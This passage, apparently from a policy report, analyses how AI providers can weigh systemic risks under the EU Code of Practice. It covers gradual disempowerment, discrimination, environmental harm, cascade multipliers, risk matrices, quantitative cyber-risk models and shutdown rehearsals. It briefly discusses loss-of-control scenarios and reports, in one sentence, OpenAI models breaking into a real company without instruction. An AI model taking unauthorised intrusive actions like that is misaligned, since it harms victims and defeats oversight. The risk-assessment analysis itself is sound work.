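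Samwald and colleagues limit the specified risk of loss of control to control over *a model*, so gradual disempowerment fits it poorly. A society could be gradually disempowered even if every model obeyed the company that runs it. However, the Code lists democratic processes and the concentration of power among the examples that providers must draw on when they look for other risks.

A provider can only partly manage harms that build up slowly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the result of many systems interacting, with no single defining event. Testing one model before release would therefore reveal little about this risk. The paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, for instance by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs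 can meet their needs.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors tentatively doubts that a loyal AI adviser for every citizen would solve the problem. If several states in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might find cleverer threats and make a settlement harder. The outcome depends on whether cooperation gets easier as everyone gets smarter.

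Jedlička objects more fundamentally that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit's, each harm reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them, whereas real people form movements, strike, vote and change their minds about a technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. In the simple model above, if people noticed the decline after ten years and raised the annual repairs from 3 to 5, the limit would stay at 80 and the society would survive the shock of 50.

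This makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but Jedlička does not expect a calm future. Fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour can start a bank run. Resistance also has to come early enough. If people in the model reacted only after 30 years, the limit would already be at 40.

It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If people still own the AI companies, it may be more likely that a small group of owners gains control while everyone else loses it. That would be bad for most people, but it would not disempower humanity as a whole, and it might be easier to reverse because people could tax the owners or break up their companies. The Code's examples cover this outcome better than one in which nobody is in charge.

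### Indirect damage to the environment

The environmental harms of AI include more than the electricity and water that data centres use. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for the German Informatics Society, concentrates on harms that arise because AI becomes part of the economy. It describes three stages, starting with conditions such as concentrated power, weak regulation and secrecy, which allow mechanisms that amplify damage. These mechanisms lead to visible harm, such as exhausted resources or pollution.

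One such mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. If a new model needs half as much energy per question but people ask three times as many questions, total energy use rises by 50%. Another is path dependence, in which earlier choices limit later ones. If a power company builds a gas plant for a data centre and expects to run it for 30 years, the plant may keep running even if a more efficient model is released in year five.

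The assessment combines a literature review with six interviews, two each on agriculture, oil and gas, and waste. One person selected the literature, almost all of it in English. Schön and colleagues present the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the problems are. They concede that their report may seem pessimistic because it focuses on risks, while AI could also help reduce emissions.

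The figures mostly concern direct effects. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, despite more efficient technology and more renewable energy. This fits a rebound effect but does not prove one, since the company might have grown as much with less efficient equipment. Indirect effects are harder to measure. If an oil company uses AI to find more oil, measuring AI's effect requires estimating how much the company would have found without it.

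Here are the three slow harms under the four characteristics that matter most in this dispute:

| Characteristic | Discrimination | Gradual disempowerment | Indirect environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High velocity | mostly no | no | no |
| Compounding or cascading | yes, from jobs to loans | yes, from the economy to politics | yes, through rebound effects |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | partly | yes, if institutions lose the power to act | yes, since carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
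| Asymmetric impact | only if one model counts as one event | no, since many companies and governments contribute | no, since many companies and users contribute |

### The dispute over the Code

In its comments on the Code's first draft, CDT (2024) objected that the list of systemic risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights for which evidence already existed. In March 2025, the third draft made assessing discrimination risks optional. Some of the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act protested in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), calling it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code of practice.

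CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) responds to three arguments for the change. The first was that companies would find it easier to follow a code similar to their existing safety policies. The signatories reply that this similarity is not an advantage, because nearly all of these policies neglect human rights. The second was that discrimination arises in the finished product, not in the model. They reply that the Act requires the model's provider to assess systemic risks even if other companies also have duties. This reply is convincing for bias that comes from the model's training.

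The third argument was that a systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities. According to the letter, this is a misreading, because a model can also fall under the rules due to its impact. But the provision on impact determines which models the rules cover, while the definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The drafters had the stronger argument on the wording, even if the legislators intended something else.

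According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei thought model providers had won "important concessions" and had no excuse not to follow the final Code. He and other members of the European Parliament also complained of late cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment.

In the Code's defence, none of the six characteristics is required, and the search for further risks includes fundamental rights and society, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The Code also names discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate as possible sources of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues accept that these harms can therefore enter the assessment but doubt that providers will consistently include them. Their doubt is reasonable because a provider can drop discrimination from the assessment at the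 selection stage.

Discrimination probably left the mandatory list mainly because the drafters later read "high-impact capabilities" more narrowly, not because of the characteristics. They had already used four of the characteristics to select risks for the second draft, which still listed discrimination. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs of the final chapter also asked the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Removing "high velocity" from the Code would not change this narrower reading. The complaint about sudden harms is stronger against OpenAI and Meta, whose "instantaneous or irremediable" test can exclude a harm because it is slow and repairable.

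### Whether slow harms leave enough time

Regulators' delays weaken the best argument for giving slow harms less attention before release, which is that courts and regulators can deal with them later. In the earlier comparison of a fast and a slow harm, a provider that needed six months to fix a problem could still prevent 90% of a harm spread evenly over five years. But regulators are often much slower. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. A correction that took two and a half years would prevent only half of the five-year harm, and even less if nobody noticed the harm in the first year.

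Delay also makes some harms harder to correct. Suppose a country can emit another 400 units of carbon dioxide before it causes irreversible damage, and it emits 40 a year. If it starts reducing emissions now at a steady rate, it can take 20 years to reach zero, because it will emit 20 × 40 / 2 = 400 units in that time. If it waits five years, it has 200 units left and only ten years to reach zero, half the time it would have had without the delay.

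Discrimination can also get harder to correct the longer it continues. An employer that stops using a biased hiring model after one year may still have the staff who used to read applications. After ten years, those people may have left, and the employer's records of "successful" staff will reflect the model's past choices. A replacement model trained on those records may learn the same bias. Many rejected applicants will also never learn why the employer rejected them, so they have no reason to go to court.

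*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this reasoning to government. Officials deal with urgent problems first, and whenever they let AI make a decision, they lose some practice in making it themselves. Eventually they may keep the formal authority to overrule AI but lack the expertise. The argument is theoretical and concerns a future with much more capable AI. Governments could prevent some of this loss of expertise by training officials and having them regularly decide cases without AI.

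Delay in correcting a harm can increase the number of victims without making the correction harder. If TikTok changed its recommendation algorithm tomorrow, many future users would benefit as much as if the Commission had never investigated. A hosted model's provider can also correct a bias for all its customers at once, if someone finds it.

Other regulators also depend on what the model's provider tells them. The civil society groups warn in CDT's letter that if a provider does not select a risk, it could claim it need not share information about that risk with the companies that build on its model. Rejected applicants can rely on existing discrimination law, but a court needs evidence, and the provider may be the only company able to compare the model's decisions across hundreds of products.

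Someone also has to watch for harms that never become urgent. In their statement, the Code's chairs warned that the AI Office's staff constantly face pressing deadlines, so nobody has the job of following trends at the frontier of AI. They proposed a separate foresight unit. They had new capabilities in mind, but the unit could also track slow changes in hiring, energy use and government that no single incident report would reveal.

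## How a provider can weigh the characteristics

Harms as different as slow environmental damage and the CrowdStrike outage each have some of the Code's characteristics. The table rates the main incidents and harms so far on the four characteristics that describe how a harm unfolds.

| Incident or harm | Cascading | High velocity | Asymmetric impact | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on Silicon Valley Bank | partly, since other banks had runs the same month | yes | yes, a small group of connected depositors | mostly no, since the government guaranteed the deposits |
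| CrowdStrike outage | partly, from crashed computers to cancelled flights | yes | yes, one file | mostly no |
| Grok's sexualised images | partly, since users probably copied one another | yes | yes, one new function | yes, for the victims |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | hardly | partly, since it took days | yes, one test | mostly no |
| Attacks on the PHP flaws | no | yes, since attempts began before the fix | potentially, since most websites run PHP | mostly no, as far as anyone knows |
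| Published weights of a dangerous model | possibly | depends on the misuse | yes, one release | yes |
| Bias in hiring | yes, from jobs to loans | mostly no | only if one model counts as one event | partly |
| Gradual disempowerment | yes | no | no | yes |
| Indirect environmental damage | yes | no | no | yes |

None of the four characteristics has a yes in every row of the table, so none is necessary for a risk to be systemic. None is sufficient either. A hammer can blind someone instantly and permanently without endangering anyone else, so even a fast, irreversible harm may not be systemic.

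An assessor who counted how many of the characteristics each risk has would give the CrowdStrike outage and environmental damage similar scores. However, the outage was sudden and mostly repairable, while environmental damage is slow and largely permanent.

In the five incidents at the top, velocity and asymmetric impact usually appear together. This may only reflect which events make the news, since people notice a harm more easily when it starts suddenly from a single trigger.

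### What each characteristic changes

A provider can weigh each characteristic by considering how it affects the provider's estimate of the harm. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for this, but Measure 3.4 already requires the provider to estimate probability and severity.

| Characteristic | What it changes | What the provider has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding or cascading | the total harm | how much further harm each unit of harm causes |
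| High velocity | how much of the harm a response can prevent | how long the harm takes and how long the response takes |
| Asymmetric impact | the probability | how many people or events could set it off |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | the cost of repair and the value of waiting | what repair would cost and what the provider could learn from a delay |

The Code's other two characteristics, capability-dependence and reach-dependence, are mainly useful for deciding when to redo the estimate, for instance after the model improves or gains many users.

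For a harm that people can express in money, the expected loss per year is roughly

p × D × 1/(1 − R) × (1 − m),

where *p* is the probability of the event in a year, *D* the direct harm, *R* the further harm that each unit of harm causes, and *m* the share of the harm that a response prevents.

Irreversibility affects *D*. If people can undo the harm, the cost of repair limits the loss, as in the example of the published model, though *D* should also include whatever they suffer in the meantime. Irreversibility also makes it more valuable to wait before a step like publishing weights, but the formula leaves out timing.

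The term 1/(1 − R) is the cascade multiplier, which gave the expected number of failures in an earlier example. One euro of direct harm causes *R* euros of further harm, which cause R² euros more, and so on. The total is

S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying by *R* gives the same series without its first term, so RS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − R).

The total harm is twice the direct harm when *R* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and twenty times when it is 0.95. If *R* is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and the harm grows until people stop it or nothing is left to damage.

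In practice, *R* changes as losses spread. Spare capital or staff absorb the first losses, but once a hospital is full, each additional patient does more harm to the others. An estimate of *R* from small incidents may therefore be too low for a large one. The multiplier applies only to chains of failures. If a shared fault disables a million devices, all of that damage is direct and belongs in *D*.

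### Counting each effect once

The earlier bank example shows how easily an assessor can count a harm twice. In the first version, where the failures themselves destroyed no assets, banks B, C and D lost 60, 10 and 2. These add up to 72, but A had failed to repay only 60. The other 12 is part of that 60, counted again as one bank passed its losses to the next. *R* should include only new harm, such as the assets that each failure destroyed in the second version.

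A provider can also count responses twice. If it estimates *R* from past incidents in which people stepped in, that estimate already reflects their response, so subtracting the response again through *m* would understate the risk.

A provider can also overstate a risk by counting the same characteristic twice. It might include all the damage from a permanent harm in *D* and then raise the severity by another level because the harm is permanent. Or it might raise *p* because a single event would do enormous damage, although *D* already accounts for that damage. Only the number of possible triggers and the likelihood of each should affect *p*.

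### Two risks with the same direct loss

Suppose a model creates two risks, each with a direct expected loss of €10 million a year. The first consists of 1,000 separate errors that cost €10,000 each. Monitoring catches most of them in time, which prevents 80% of the loss. The second is a 1% chance of an event that does €1 billion of direct damage, has an *R* of 0.5 and ends before anyone can respond.

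| | Separate errors | One large event |
|---|---|---|
| Direct expected loss | €10 million | €10 million |
| Cascade multiplier | 1 | 2 |
| Share that a response prevents | 80% | 0% |
| Expected loss | €2 million | €20 million |

The large event is ten times as risky because the cascade doubles the risk and the lack of time to respond multiplies it by five.

The provider would probably conclude the reverse from its own records. Over ten years, the errors would cost about €20 million, and there is a 90% chance that the large event would not happen.

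Wider access could increase the difference further. The 1% might come from 10,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the event. If ten times as many people had access, the probability would rise to about 9.5% and the expected loss to about €190 million.

### Severity in human rights practice

Money is a poor measure of some harms, such as a death or a fake nude picture. Human rights practice instead uses a test from the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) explains that a company should judge severity by scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediable character (the limits on restoring victims to at least the equivalent of their situation before the harm).

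Compensation counts only as far as it achieves this. An impact can be severe on any one of the three grounds. That rule would avoid the problem with averaging, where a fake nude of one teenager received the same score as a wave of fraudulent advertisements.

When a company can't address every impact at once, it should begin with the most severe ones and those that a late response would make impossible to remedy. The United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away to find work, so that a late ruling can't easily give them their jobs back. By this standard, a harm can be urgent even if it develops slowly.

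Probability also matters less in this test, because a low probability alone doesn't justify giving a severe potential impact less priority. In the formula above, by contrast, halving the probability has the same effect as halving the harm, so a provider can dismiss a terrible harm by choosing a small enough *p*, which is often the number it knows least about. But the human rights test is little help to a provider with thirty severe risks and enough staff for five. A sensible compromise is to use severity to decide which risks get a full analysis, and expected loss to help decide how much protection each one needs.

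### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which combines a probability rating and a severity rating into a priority. Safety Gate's grid is an example, and the Code allows matrices as a format for risk estimates.

Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks can get the same rating. In Safety Gate's grid, for example, a product is a serious risk whether its chance of killing the user is 60% or 1 in 5,000.

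A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one sets thresholds at a 50% probability and €50 million of harm. A hazard is low if it is below both thresholds, medium if it is above one and high if it is above both.

| Hazard | Probability | Harm | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | €10 million | medium | €6.5 million |
| B | 40% | €35 million | low | €14 million |
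| C | 10% | €65 million | medium | €6.5 million |

The matrix ranks A and C above B, although B's expected loss is more than twice that of either. A random ranking would do better on average. Cox found that matrices can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. It is certainly common for AI providers, whose models make many small errors and might, very rarely, contribute to a disaster.

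Finer divisions reduce these mistakes, but a two-axis grid still doesn't show *R* or *m* separately. The two risks in the earlier example might appear as "almost certain, minor" and "unlikely, severe", and a reader could not tell that monitoring prevents most of the first and none of the second. Cox advises using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, but doesn't say that everyone should abandon them. A provider could keep the format if it also stated how far it had followed the chain of effects and what response it had assumed.

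### Quantitative models of AI risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, as a stand-in for how likely and how severe the harm is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the harm itself.

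*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable institutions. For each kind, it calculates the expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5^4).

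An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is also the product of the chances of completing each one. If three steps have chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If AI raises the 40% to 80%, the attack succeeds twice as often, so it helps to know which steps attackers usually fail at.

The researchers first estimated the damage without AI. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed the results, and then estimated again. For the remaining scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with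 different backgrounds. They then drew random values from all these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

Expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They were higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks. None of the four numbers accounted for most of the increase across all the scenarios.

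In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the losses. According to the simulated experts, current tools might mislead skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the largest possible losses and so lowered the average.

For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are also out of date, because OpenAI's models have since broken into a real company without being told to.

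The method suits some of the Code's characteristics better than others. It covers asymmetric impact fairly well, because the number of attackers is one of its inputs. Cascades are harder to model. In the scenario about criminals who steal and sell passwords, the researchers modelled the theft in detail but only approximated the ransomware attacks that follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends that a model of cyber risk consider possible spread to other systems. Velocity is mostly missing, because the nine models don't include how defenders might react. Irreversibility isn't measured separately, because the result is a yearly sum in dollars.

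The method isn't meant for every systemic risk. Murray and colleagues don't claim in the methodology paper that it works for diffuse harms that build up through cascades, such as labour market disruption.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses similar calculations to look for thresholds that all companies could share. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased this by 1%, the additional harm would be $5 billion a year, with an interval from $1 billion to $10 billion. The calculation also multiplies the harm by a factor for how the provider releases its model. The factor is 1 for public access through the provider's servers, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for published weights. For biological weapons, the paper finds too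 little evidence to support any threshold.

Measure 3.3 of the Code requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. According to the paper, nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify how their systems might fail, while a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings where nobody can list all the possible failures. A provider can therefore choose among very different methods and still plausibly argue that it follows the Code.

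### False precision

The €20 million figure in the example depends on guesses for *p* and *R*. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and *R* from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected loss could range from €1.25 million to €250 million. A provider could pick the values that suit it, and readers might trust the resulting figure more than they would trust the word "moderate".

Murray and colleagues reply that when researchers publish numbers, experts can see where they disagree and improve the estimates together. The methodology paper adds that people can compare a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage with the actual losses, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase is much harder to prove wrong. This argument is good when harms are frequent, as with ransomware, but weaker for a disaster with a 1% chance per year, since ten years without one would prove little.

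For rare disasters, a better defence is that a decision often needs only a rough number. If *R* is 0.5, the large event in the example is the bigger risk whenever its probability is above 0.1% a year. Experts who can't agree whether the probability is 0.5% or 2% can still agree on which risk to reduce first. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly argues that thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty, so that people know when they are getting close to one.

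The expected-loss calculation fails for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then give an infinite expected loss, so a provider could not compare two such risks or show that a safeguard had reduced one.

A limit on the probability avoids this problem. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI provider could set a similar limit, although nobody can yet show that a powerful model meets one that strict.

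### What changes in practice

A provider that weighs the characteristics this way would write more detailed scenarios, with estimates of when the harm begins, when the provider would notice it, when a response would take effect and when the damage would become permanent. They would also trace the harm beyond the first victim. A scenario about biased hiring, for example, would include the loans that rejected applicants can't get, and when the employer would no longer have staff who know how to select applicants themselves.

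Acceptance criteria would depend on the speed of the harm. For a harm that is over within minutes, a provider should rely only on safeguards that work before it starts or stop it automatically. Measure 4.1 allows providers to add risk estimates to their capability tiers. For a rare disaster, a ceiling, such as at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losses above €1 billion, may be more useful than an average.

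The provider also has to decide whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. Safety Gate uses only the highest grade, but that would be a mistake here. If a model creates ten independent risks, each with a 1% chance per year of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Safety margins should be wider when *R* is close to 1. Suppose the true *R* is 0.1 higher than the provider's estimate. The provider has then underestimated the total harm by about a seventh if the estimate was 0.3, and by half if it was 0.8.

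Staged release gives better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If 1,000 vetted users try a model for a month and none causes serious harm, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 similar users would do so in a month. A trial of this size is useful for finding ordinary errors, but it provides almost no evidence about a misuse that one person in a million would attempt. For rare misuse, the main benefits of staged release are that fewer people could attack and defenders have more time to patch their systems.

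Experts seem to value risk assessment before release more than staged release. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, while staged release was not among the eight measures that stood out. The survey recorded opinions on the assumption that companies would carry out every measure well, so it can't show what works in practice.

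A provider should also rehearse a shutdown, because otherwise it can only guess *m*. If a harm unfolds evenly over four hours, a shutdown after one hour prevents 75% of it, and a shutdown after three hours prevents 25%. Staff may expect to need one hour and discover in a night-time rehearsal that they need three. If the €1 billion event unfolded this way, the expected loss would be €5 million a year with the faster shutdown and €15 million with the slower one.

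Customers should take part in the rehearsal. If a provider switches off a widely used model, every product that depends on it stops at once, much as in the CrowdStrike outage. If the provider doesn't know whether hospitals can manage without the model, its staff may hesitate to switch it off while the harm continues.
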